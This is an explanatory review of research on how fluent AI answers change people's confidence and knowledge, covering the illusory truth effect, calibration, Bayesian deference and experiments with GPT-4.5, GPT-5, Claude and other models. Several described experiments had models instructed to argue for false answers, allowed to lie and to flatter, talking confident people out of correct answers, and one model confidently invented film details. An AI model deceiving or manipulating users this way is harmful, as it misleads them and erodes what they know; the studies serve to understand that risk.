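# How fluent AI answers affect people's confidence in what they already know

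## What people know, how sure they are, and what a fluent answer can change

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write well-organised prose whether or not its content is correct. People often consult them about things they already partly know. In recent years, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to test whether people hold on to what they knew when such an answer is wrong, and how sure of it they remain. Many of the ideas behind these experiments come from older research on advice, memory and belief.

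Suppose a parent is helping a child with biology homework that asks whether a starfish has a brain. The parent is about 95% sure it doesn't, but asks a chatbot to check. The chatbot explains in three tidy paragraphs that a starfish has a ring of nerves around its mouth, a nerve running down each arm, and a small central brain that coordinates them. It is right about the nerves, but starfish have no brain.

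### Five things that can change

The parent may write "yes" on the worksheet. Researchers measure how often this happens with a switch rate, the share of cases in which a person replaces their own answer with the one the AI argues for.

Confidence is how likely a person says their answer is to be right, usually from 0 to 100%. It can fall without the answer changing, as when the parent still writes "no" but would now give it a 70% chance of being right. A person can also become more confident in a wrong answer, which is arguably worse because someone who feels sure has little reason to check.

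People can also decline to answer, and some experiments offer "I don't know" as a response. Suspending judgement is often sensible for someone who has no idea, but a fluent answer can discourage it. For example, a parent who would have left a question blank may write down the AI's answer instead.

Memory can change too. A week later, the parent may have a false memory that a nature documentary they watched years ago mentioned the starfish's brain. Psychologists have long studied a closely related phenomenon, the misinformation effect, in which false information received after an event alters a person's memory of it.

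The remaining outcome is whether people come to doubt true statements. When the parent next reads in a textbook that starfish have no brain, they may doubt it. To measure this, researchers have people rate both true and false statements and calculate discernment, which is how much more they believe the true ones than the false ones. Someone who becomes equally suspicious of everything believes fewer falsehoods, but their discernment does not improve.

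### Calibration

Confidence should match accuracy, so high confidence suits a person who is usually right. Psychologists call this match calibration. To measure it, a researcher collects many answers with a confidence rating for each, groups the answers by rating, and calculates the percentage in each group that are right. A calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. If only 60% of those answers are right, the person is overconfident at that level. A person can be calibrated without knowing any of the answers. Someone who guesses on every two-option question, rates each guess at 50% and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated.

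A pure guess on a two-option question is right half the time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students rate their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100% and treated 0 as a coin flip in their analysis, so a rating of 21% corresponds to a probability of about 60% of being right. Confidence figures from studies with different scales are therefore not directly comparable.

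### Answer, advice, second answer

The same experiment uses the usual method for studying advice, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A person gives an answer and a confidence rating, receives advice, then gives both again. Jones and colleagues gave 123 students 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts in the first of their four experiments. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular side. In the fifth discussion, it always argued against the student's answer, and the side it argued was correct for about half of the students.

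On that fifth question, 79% of students switched. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 51% before the conversation to 47% afterwards, because many students went from right to wrong and almost as many went from wrong to right. Average confidence on the slider rose from 21% to 76%. Measuring accuracy alone would have made the conversations seem to have very little effect.

This is also why a study cannot show that an AI answer displaced knowledge unless it records people's answers before they see the AI's. Suppose researchers show people a wrong AI answer, then ask the question, and 40% get it wrong. Some of these people may have known the right answer beforehand, while others may have already held the mistaken view or had no view. A control group that never sees the AI answer helps somewhat. If 20% of the controls are wrong, the AI answer raised the error rate by 20 percentage points. But like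 the accuracy figures above, that is a net figure, so it does not identify the people who lost knowledge they had. Even a recorded switch from right to wrong is weak evidence on a two-option question, because the first answer may have been a lucky guess. Researchers need the confidence rating given with that first answer to tell a guess from knowledge.

Asking people afterwards what they used to think is a poor substitute for asking them beforehand. In *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2024) ran four experiments with 773 people, who read trivia statements and then said whether they had known those statements, and some new ones, before the experiment. They claimed prior knowledge more often for the statements they had just read, and also gave sources for this supposed knowledge. Similarly, a person who has read an AI answer may sincerely report having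 thought so all along.

The design has weaknesses of its own. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, and outside the laboratory few people write down a guess before they open a chatbot. People also sometimes change their answer when asked twice, even with no advice in between. Jones and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a person who is certain never switches by chance and a person who is wholly unsure does so half the time. This gave an average baseline of 40% on the fifth question. The assumption is probably generous, but having a group answer twice without advice would measure directly how often people switch by chance.

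### Fluency and the illusory truth effect

Fluency is the ease with which people read and understand a text, and people tend to take it as a sign of truth. This can be reasonable, since claims often become familiar because they are correct. Most of the evidence for the tendency comes from experiments on repetition.

In the original experiment, described in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave students 60 statements about areas such as politics, sports and the arts. The statements were plausible, but most students were unlikely to know whether they were true. The students rated how certain they were that each one was true or false, then returned twice, at two-week intervals, to rate further lists that repeated some of the statements. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others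 stayed the same. Later researchers named this the illusory truth effect. Most now study it by having people read a batch of statements, often while rating something irrelevant such as how interesting each one is, and then judge the truth of a mixed list of old and new statements.

The illusory truth effect is modest and very well documented. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. This means the average repeated statement scores higher than roughly 64% of new ones. They had some concerns about bias in 139 of the studies, mostly because the researchers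 had not registered their plans in advance, but those studies did not report reliably different effects. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran a preregistered test with data from 567 people and also found the effect, both immediately after the first reading and again after a day, a week and a month.

Repeating a statement also makes people surer of their judgement about its truth, whether or not the statement is true, according to *The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024).

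It is less clear whether fluency explains these effects. If ease of reading makes a statement seem true, then making it easier to read should have that effect even without repetition. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested this with 229 students, who judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students called more of them true when the text was in clearly visible blue or red than when it was in paler colours. The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two similar experiments. Their participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier, but they did not judge those statements true more often. Aktepe and Heck pooled these results with the published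 ones and concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

A rival account, the referential theory, holds that a statement seems true when its parts connect with things a person already has in memory and those connections fit together. Repetition strengthens the connections. Ye and colleagues treat the two accounts as compatible, but the difference could matter quite a lot for a chatbot's answer. The starfish reply may persuade because it reads smoothly, or because it links an invented brain to a nerve ring and five arms that the parent can easily picture.

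All this limits how far the older research applies to AI. A chatbot's answer is usually new to its reader, so repetition plays little part at first, and the experiments that varied only ease of reading found small effects or none. There is little direct evidence on polished AI text. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people graded answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the graders relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. That fits the fluency account, but nobody compared a polished answer with a clumsy version of the same answer, and the graders were not defending beliefs of their own.

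### Whether knowledge protects

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repeating a statement makes it seem truer even when it contradicts common knowledge. Researchers had assumed for decades that repetition works only on statements whose truth people do not know. On that assumption, reading several times that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth should not persuade someone who knows that it is the Pacific.

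They also compared two models of how people judge whether a statement is true. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that they go by fluency and so answer "true", and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have neither to go on. If knowledge comes first, fluency matters only when retrieval fails, and the chance of calling a false statement true is (1−K)[F + (1−F)G]. If fluency comes first, the chance is F + (1−F)(1−K)G. In an invented example, people recognise a falsehood 90% of the time and guess "true" half the time when they have nothing else to go on. If repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2, wrong "true" verdicts rise from 5% to 6% in the knowledge-first model and from 5% to 24% in the fluency-first model. The 2015 data fitted only the fluency-first model.

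Later research supports part of the finding. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, found that repetition raised belief at every level of plausibility. The effect was larger for ambiguous statements, which they attributed to the task's measure of belief leaving little room for movement at the extremes. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed data from two earlier studies and also found that the effect was usually larger for ambiguous statements.

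The claim that fluency comes before knowledge is more doubtful. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) ran three experiments in which they told people either that most of the statements they would see were true or that most were false. The fluency-first model did better than the original knowledge-first model in all three. But the results did not rule out a revised knowledge-first model, which allows for people being better at confirming truths than at spotting falsehoods, and in some analyses it did better than the fluency-first model. In the third experiment, the estimate of F for repeated statements was 0.08 when people expected few true statements and 0.26 when they expected many. These expectations should not change how easily a sentence reads, so F probably measures something besides fluency.

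*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) acknowledges that the basic finding has held up, including in children, but a reanalysis of seven existing data sets found that the two models fitted about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 people favoured the knowledge-first model. One added wildly implausible statements. Repetition still raised belief in these by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. In the other, people saw a hint that brought the relevant knowledge to mind. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though not well, and the hint did not reduce the effect of repetition.

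So knowledge seems to weaken the effect without removing it. Being 95% sure gives the parent some protection against a claim that merely sounds familiar. But a chatbot's answer is also testimony from a source that may well be more accurate than the parent, so it is reasonable to give it some weight.

### When deferring is reasonable

How much weight depends on two numbers. Let c be the parent's confidence and r the chance that the adviser is right on questions of this kind. The question has two possible answers and the adviser disagrees, so exactly one of the two is right. Either the parent is right and the adviser wrong, which has probability c(1−r), or the parent is wrong and the adviser right, which has probability (1−c)r. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds for the parent's own answer are now

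c(1−r) to (1−c)r.

Suppose the parent answers 1,000 such questions at 95% confidence and the chatbot is right 90% of the time. The parent is right on 950, and the chatbot is wrong on 95 of those. The parent is wrong on the other 50, and the chatbot is right on 45 of those. They therefore disagree 140 times, and the parent is right in 95 of those cases, or about 68%. The parent should keep the answer "no" but be much less sure of it.

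Switching to the adviser's answer improves the chance of being right only when (1−c)r is larger than c(1−r), which simplifies to r being larger than c. The table shows how confident a person should remain in their own answer after the adviser disagrees.

| Own confidence before | Adviser right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 39% | 14% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 63% | 31% | 4% |
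| 95% | 95% | 89% | 68% | 16% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 92% | 50% |

An adviser who is right half the time should not change anyone's confidence. When a good adviser disagrees with them, people should become somewhat less sure of even a well-founded answer, so a drop in confidence after reading a wrong AI answer does not by itself show that they made a mistake. Switching to a false answer can also be reasonable. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students had learned after each of four conversations that the assistant had been right. It then argued for a false answer to a fifth question, chosen because the student was unsure of it, and 96% of these students accepted the false answer. Their starting confidence was somewhere near 60% and the assistant had been right every time, so they had good reason to think its answer was more likely to be right than their own.

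The formula assumes that confidence is calibrated. If the parent is right on only 80% of the answers they give with 95% confidence, then c is 0.80, the probability that "no" is correct falls to 31%, and the parent should switch. Such overconfidence is easy to produce. When Jones and colleagues tested their questions on 90 students, average confidence was 64% and 47% of answers were right, though the researchers had deliberately picked questions that people get wrong.

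It also assumes that the parent and the chatbot make mistakes independently. A model trained on human writing may repeat its readers' misconceptions, so that both are wrong on the same questions. If both are wrong on 30 of the 1,000 questions, rather than the 5 expected under independence, the chatbot alone is wrong on 70 and the parent alone on 20. When they disagree, the parent's answer then has a 78% chance of being right, compared with 68% under independence. Switching to the chatbot's answer still becomes the better choice when r passes c. But shared errors make agreement less reassuring, because the chatbot may be repeating the parent's misconception.

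In practice r is the harder number to know. It differs between models and between kinds of question, and a system that is right 90% of the time overall may do far worse on the question at hand. The formula also leaves out the chatbot's reasons, which are evidence beyond its track record if the parent can check them. Polished writing should change the parent's confidence only if polished answers are right more often than clumsy ones, which isn't the case for a model that writes equally well when it is wrong.

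## Arguing people out of answers they were sure of

In the experiment described above, students gave up answers that they had been only slightly more than 50% sure of. Jones and colleagues had picked those questions to make persuasion as likely as possible. In two of their three later experiments, the adviser argued against answers that people were very sure of.

### How the experiments worked

All four experiments used the method described earlier, in which people answer, receive advice and answer again. The first three used the same 30 questions, and the fourth used 24 of them. One question describes a person in a canoe on a swimming pool who takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the water, and asks whether the pool's water level goes up or down. (It goes down.) Another asks whether two people in a room of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday. (They are.)

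The researchers used each person's first answers to choose the five questions that person would discuss. In Experiment 1, the first four were those on which the student had given their two most confident correct answers and two most confident wrong answers. The fifth, which supplied the main results, was one the student was unsure of.

The conversations took place by text message and lasted a little over a minute on average, with about six messages in each. The researchers limited the adviser's messages to 300 characters. They asked GPT-4.5 to build rapport and allowed it to lie. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

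The researchers also varied the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser defended the correct answer on all four early questions, a mixed adviser on two, and an unhelpful adviser on none. Whatever its record, the adviser agreed with the student's first answer on two of the four questions and disagreed on the other two. It always disagreed on the fifth question.

The researchers measured its influence on that last question by the switch rate and by confidence change, which also picks up people who waver without switching. To calculate confidence change, they counted confidence in the adviser's answer as positive and confidence in the opposite answer as negative, then halved the difference between the two ratings. A student who goes from 95% confidence in "up" to 60% confidence in "down" has moved from −95 to +60, a change of about 78 points.

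### Feedback and the adviser's record

In Experiment 1, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). In Experiment 2, another 128 students did the same tasks without this feedback. The table gives the switch rates on the fifth question.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 95% | 90% |
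| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong every time | 61% | 89% |

Confidence followed the same pattern. With feedback, it moved 48 points towards the helpful adviser's answer, 30 towards the mixed adviser's and 19 towards the unhelpful adviser's. Without feedback, it moved between 43 and 46 points in all three groups.

Feedback made a bad adviser less persuasive, but not by as much as it should have. When nothing is known about an adviser beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession estimates its reliability by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record. After four straight failures, the adviser has a one in six chance of being right next time. The students were about 60% sure of their own answers. The formula for reasonable deference gives those answers an 88% chance of being right when this adviser disagreed, so hardly anyone should have switched.

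Yet 61% did, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers expected from chance alone. The formula leaves out the adviser's arguments, which seem to have persuaded students who had good reason to distrust the adviser. In a final survey, students who had met the unhelpful adviser rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers.

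Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The design gave students very little evidence of whether their adviser was reliable. Both the helpful and the unhelpful adviser agreed with two answers that a student was sure of and disagreed with two others. The helpful adviser agreed with the correct answers and the unhelpful one with the incorrect answers, but students were very confident of all four, so they had to judge the adviser by the quality of its arguments. Outside the laboratory, an AI that was always wrong would contradict most of what its users know, and they would probably notice.

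The students noticed some difference between the advisers. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the adviser had been wrong, they rated the helpful one 3.0 and the other two 4.0. But this did not make them less likely to accept the unhelpful adviser's answer on the last question.

### Answers held with 95% confidence

Experiment 3 is the most relevant to people who already know something. The last question for each of the 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their confidence in those answers averaged 95%. If zero on the confidence slider means a coin flip, 95% corresponds to a 97.5% chance of being right. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

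The researchers randomly assigned students to a helpful or an unhelpful adviser, with or without feedback. Instead of a conversation, about half of the students saw only a message from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. This made eight groups of 39 to 61 students.

| | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a bare hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, adviser right four times | 67% | 25% |
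| Feedback, adviser wrong four times | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, adviser right four times | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, adviser wrong four times | 48% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students gave up their correct answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Confidence moved 39 points towards the wrong answer in conversations and 20 points after hints. The researchers' formula for chance switching predicts that only about 3% of students this sure of their answers would switch.

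The comparison with hints is useful because it does not depend on that formula. Both groups learned that an AI disagreed with them, so the additional switching must come from the conversation. But unlike a hint, a conversation lets the AI give reasons, reply to objections and be friendly, so the experiment cannot measure how much of the additional switching came from fluent writing.

Feedback mattered here too. Students who had seen the adviser proved right switched answers about three times as often as those who had seen it proved wrong. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser was slightly more persuasive than the helpful one, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

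Jones and colleagues conclude from all four experiments that trust in AI advisers starts high and is then lost rather than gained. The evidence for the first claim is good, but Experiment 3 casts some doubt on the second. Students who learned that the adviser had been right four times switched in 67% of cases, compared with 38% for students whose adviser was equally accurate but who got no confirmation of it. With around 50 students in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. In Experiments 1 and 2, nearly everyone deferred to the helpful adviser anyway, so feedback could do little to increase trust, but it can do more when people are sure of their own answers.

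A good record also raised the figure for bare hints, from 6% to 25%, which suggests that students could trust the adviser without building a relationship with it. They may simply have learned that its answers tended to be right, as they would with a thermometer.

### How much knowledge was lost

Most of these students may not have lost any knowledge, even though they dropped a correct answer that they had held with 95% confidence.

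The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on them. Across the four experiments, people gave about a fifth of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so people who were both confident and correct were often partly lucky.

How much of it was luck depends on how often people who don't know an answer still get it right. Take 100 of these confident answers, 55 right and 45 wrong. If people who didn't know were right half the time, 90 of them would account for the 45 errors, and only 10 of the 55 correct answers came from knowledge. But some of the questions play on common misconceptions. If these left people who didn't know right only a quarter of the time, there were 60 of them, and 40 of the 55 correct answers came from knowledge. The data fit either assumption, so the students who switched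 may have been mostly knowledgeable or mostly lucky.

Whether a student should have switched also depends on how overconfident they were. An adviser with four successes and no failures has a five in six chance of being right next time, by Laplace's rule. If a student's answer really had a 97.5% chance of being right, it still has an 89% chance after this adviser disagrees, so the student should keep it. But a student who is right on only 55% of such answers should switch, because the disagreement lowers that chance to 20%.

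Students who received feedback had some evidence that the lower figure was closer to the truth, because they had just found out that two of the four confident answers they discussed were wrong. Those with the helpful adviser had also learned that it was right both times it disagreed with them. Their switch rate of 67% therefore seems fairly reasonable, even though those who switched gave up a correct answer. The students without feedback had no such evidence. Going by their own confidence ratings, the 38% and 48% who switched gave in too easily, unless the arguments were very good. But given how often confident answers were actually right, deferring to a good adviser would have been a sensible habit. Experiment 3 shows only the harm this habit can do, because every student was right about the last question and every adviser argued for the wrong answer.

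Only 27 of the 420 students got a plain factual question last, so the experiment provides little evidence about remembered facts, such as whether a starfish has a brain. The most common last question, given to 58 students, was whether there are more legal chess positions or more atoms in the universe. There are more atoms, but very few people could show why.

Another 47 students got a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. They had to say when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, and anyone who sees why can check it for themselves. GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5. Across the first three experiments, it conceded in 54% of the conversations where it had to defend that answer. Students in those conversations faced little opposition, so the 42% would probably have been higher with an adviser that never conceded.

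Other features of the study limit how far the result applies. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology undergraduates at one American university. They earned nothing extra for being right, and the researchers recorded their beliefs only right after each conversation. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

The adviser was also trying to mislead people. A chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake usually has no instruction to keep arguing, and it may drop the mistake when a user objects. But it normally gives reasons, unlike the bare hint. For answers held this confidently, the effect of an ordinary mistake is probably between those of the hint and the conversation.

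### AI and human advisers

Experiment 4 addressed some of these problems. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults online, with an average age of 37, and replaced GPT-4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5. Some people received advice from the model, and others from a fellow participant the researchers had told which answer to defend. Everyone received feedback, and the advisers had been right on either all or half of the early questions. People again felt sure of their answer to the last question, with an average confidence of 90%, but this time only half of them had answered it correctly.

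Over all five questions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which the adviser agreed with the person from the start, so they don't measure how often people switched. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the person. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people there if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, so a good record hardly helped them.

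This may be because the human advisers often didn't know why their side was right. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One supported a true answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Feedback would have shown that such an adviser had picked the right side, but not that their explanations were worth listening to.

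The AI's advantage does not seem to come from people's respect for AI. Just over half of the people with a human adviser thought they had been talking to an AI, and they were about as easy to persuade as the rest. However, GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'.

The human advisers had no training in persuasion, so the comparison was an easy one for the AI. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with expert persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. However, a meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found that AI's performance against human persuaders varied with the model,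 the design of the conversation and the subject. The gap between 83% and 65% may therefore not hold for other topics or other ways of presenting the advice.

### When the truth had an advantage

In Experiments 1 and 2, true answers were not much easier to defend than false ones, at least on the last question, which makes persuasive AI more worrying. But the students were unsure of their answers there, so they may have known little that they could use to test what the adviser told them.

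Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from the four experiments in which an AI disagreed with someone and the AI's record could not have given the answer away. The AI succeeded 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The advantage of arguing for the truth grew with people's confidence, from about 1 percentage point for those who were 50% confident to 17 points for those who were 90% confident, according to the researchers' statistical model.

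Nearly all of this effect came from people who were right to begin with. By the model's estimates, the AI persuaded 82% of them when their confidence was 50% and 60% when it was 90%. For people who were wrong, the figures were 83% and 77%. So confidence somewhat protected correct answers, and protected mistaken ones much less. This is reassuring because it means the confident people who were right were not all lucky.

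On the early questions in Experiment 3, among students who got no feedback, the adviser won 81% of conversations in which it argued for the truth and 48% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. Students were no more likely to follow bare hints when they were true, following 25% of the true ones and 32% of the false ones. If students had known enough to reject a false answer on sight, they should have resisted false hints better than true ones. They seem to have found falsehoods easier to reject only when the adviser had to explain them.

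In Experiments 2 and 3, students who got no feedback often resisted the unhelpful adviser's false arguments on the early questions, but at the end they trusted it as much as the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

The truth advantage was also fragile. Part of it came from conversations in which the AI conceded, and when the researchers removed these, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though the link with confidence remained. The true answer was also normally the one the AI would have given if asked directly, so the advantage may only show that the AI argues better for whatever its training inclines it to say. If so, the advantage would disappear on questions where training had led the AI to a wrong answer, which are the ones that matter most for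 ordinary mistakes.

In Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded 65% of people on the last question when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. Its lead over the human advisers was larger for falsehoods than for truths, and although that difference could be chance, its false arguments worked about as often as the humans' true ones. The 63% result is also the closest to a repeat of Experiment 3, because these people had been right, and very sure of it, before a newer model argued with them.

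People who said they had studied physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly in those subjects, but they were no harder to persuade than people who had not. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade in the first three experiments.

### An easier quiz with money at stake

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used questions closer to ordinary knowledge. Its 1,242 American participants either took a ten-question quiz or tried to influence someone taking it. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted for two or three minutes per question with a human or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human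 partners earned £10 bonuses.

Every question had two options. Some tested general knowledge, and several were very easy, such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong". Others asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

| Quiz partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
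|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Human | 78% | 62% |

People working alone got 70% right. Claude helped more than the human partners when it argued for the truth and did more harm when it argued for a falsehood. A follow-up experiment used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. In that experiment, wrong arguments lowered accuracy from 75% to 58%.

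The quiz takers did not record an answer before the chat, so the experiment could not directly measure how many changed their answers. But the people who worked alone give a rough idea of what the others would have answered. On the general-knowledge questions, Claude's wrong arguments lowered accuracy from roughly 79% to 60%, so at least about a quarter of the people who would have been right on their own ended up wrong.

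That is less than the 38% to 48% of students who switched without feedback in Experiment 3. The chance of a bonus may have made people more careful, and the researchers had told them that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". The questions and models also differed, so it is hard to say which of these differences mattered. A later experiment, on reasoning problems, combined payment with feedback.

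The quiz helps answer the objection that Jones and colleagues used unusually hard questions, because in it Claude could talk some people out of answers that nearly everyone knows. On 12 of the quiz questions, more than 90% of the people working alone answered correctly. When Schoenegger and colleagues removed those 12 from the analysis, the overall drop in accuracy caused by Claude's wrong arguments shrank from 15 points to 11. Accuracy must therefore have fallen more on the very easy questions than on the rest, partly because it started higher.

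Talking to a partner who was as likely to mislead as to help also made people more confident without making them more accurate overall. Average confidence was 67% among people working alone and 79% among those paired with Claude. Claude argued for the right answer about half the time, so averaging the two figures in the table gives an accuracy of about 69% for the people paired with it, almost the same as for people working alone. Human partners raised confidence less, to 75%, and accuracy with them was about 70%.

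Claude's advantage probably didn't come from more readable prose. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the human partners' 14, and used longer sentences and harder words. On a standard readability formula, its messages scored at an eighth-grade level and the humans' between third and fourth grade. Claude also hedged less and used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In a statistical analysis, those words accounted for a small part of its advantage, though the cause may be some other feature of its writing that goes along with them.

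Jones and colleagues found instead that flattery was the best predictor of success in their own transcripts. But GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. No single feature of style seems to explain the results of both studies.

The two studies also differ on whether people can learn to distrust an AI without feedback. The quiz takers saw no correct answers until the end, but with each question they became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude when it was wrong. Their willingness to follow it when it was right did not clearly change. After people kept a correct answer with at least 80% confidence while Claude argued against it, they also followed Claude less often on later questions, 61% of the time compared with 73% before. There was no such drop with human partners.

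These analyses were exploratory, and people who resist once may be harder to persuade anyway. Still, the easier questions could plausibly explain the difference, because people who already know an answer, such as who first walked on the moon, can recognise a bad adviser without feedback.

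## Questions that people could decline to answer

Everyone in the experiments above had to pick one of two answers, even if they had no idea which was right. Outside a quiz, people can usually say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested whether people still say it when an AI answer is available. Each of the 3,132 participants got six questions about films and could decline to answer any of them. Shaw and Nave, whose experiments on reasoning problems come next, had already found that people who consult an AI that makes mistakes become less accurate and more confident, but they did not measure how often people decline to answer.

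### Why the questions were about films

If an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" and accept its answers are mostly better off. To rule out this kind of sensible delegation, Marcoccia and colleagues needed questions on which following the AI would do harm. They asked about small visual details that people rarely write about online, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. A model trained mostly on text has little information about such details and tends to make them up.

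The model was StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, though participants never saw its name. Its answers were a few confident sentences long, often with some supporting detail. For the question of which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, its answers at different times were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, and the crocodile answer included the claim that the animal suited the film's Egyptian setting. The researchers accepted a sea monster, a griffin, a dragon or a bird as correct.

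### How often people declined

In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions either alone or with the option of sending each one to the model. Those working alone declined 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could use the model. The model failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b, with 310 people, instead showed anyone who asked for advice one of three answers that the model had given in Study 1a. People in Study 1b declined 44% of the questions without the model and 3% with it.

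In both studies, the researchers counted blank responses, random typing, and statements such as "I don't know" as declining to answer. They counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues describe this as an effect of merely having access to AI. But when they later counted requests, they found that people with nothing at stake asked for advice on more than five of the six questions on average. Because nearly everyone who could consult the AI did, the experiments provide very little evidence about people who have access to an AI but don't use it.

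When people can say that they don't know also matters. According to the University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know*, the psychologist Evan Risko and two colleagues asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France. People with internet access were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know the answer. They had to say whether they knew it before looking it up, whereas people in the film experiments could read the AI's answer first. Asking the AI may have been a way of admitting ignorance. If so, people in the film experiments still noticed that they didn't know, but then believed that the AI had given them the answer.

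### Confidence and lost answers

Study 2 is the only one of the five that measured confidence. Its 812 participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. Some of them could win or lose money. Among those who could not, whose results are the simplest to interpret, average confidence was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with the AI. The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions.

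| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 17 | 1 |
| Right | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong | 55 | 89 |

People with the AI answered 99 of every 100 questions and got 10 right, while people on their own answered 83 and got 28 right. Accuracy on the questions they answered was about 10% with the AI and about 34% without it. If people with the AI had guessed on the extra 16 questions and answered the rest as they would have alone, they would still have had at least 28 right. The AI's advice must therefore have replaced at least 18 right answers in every 100 questions, nearly two-thirds of the right answers people would have given on their own. The true number could be higher, because the AI may also have helped some people to a right answer.

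People got about as many answers right as they would have by copying the AI every time. Two of the 18 stored answers roughly matched one that the researchers accepted: a white uniform with dark blue trim, and a green turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Always copying would have got up to 11% of the questions right.

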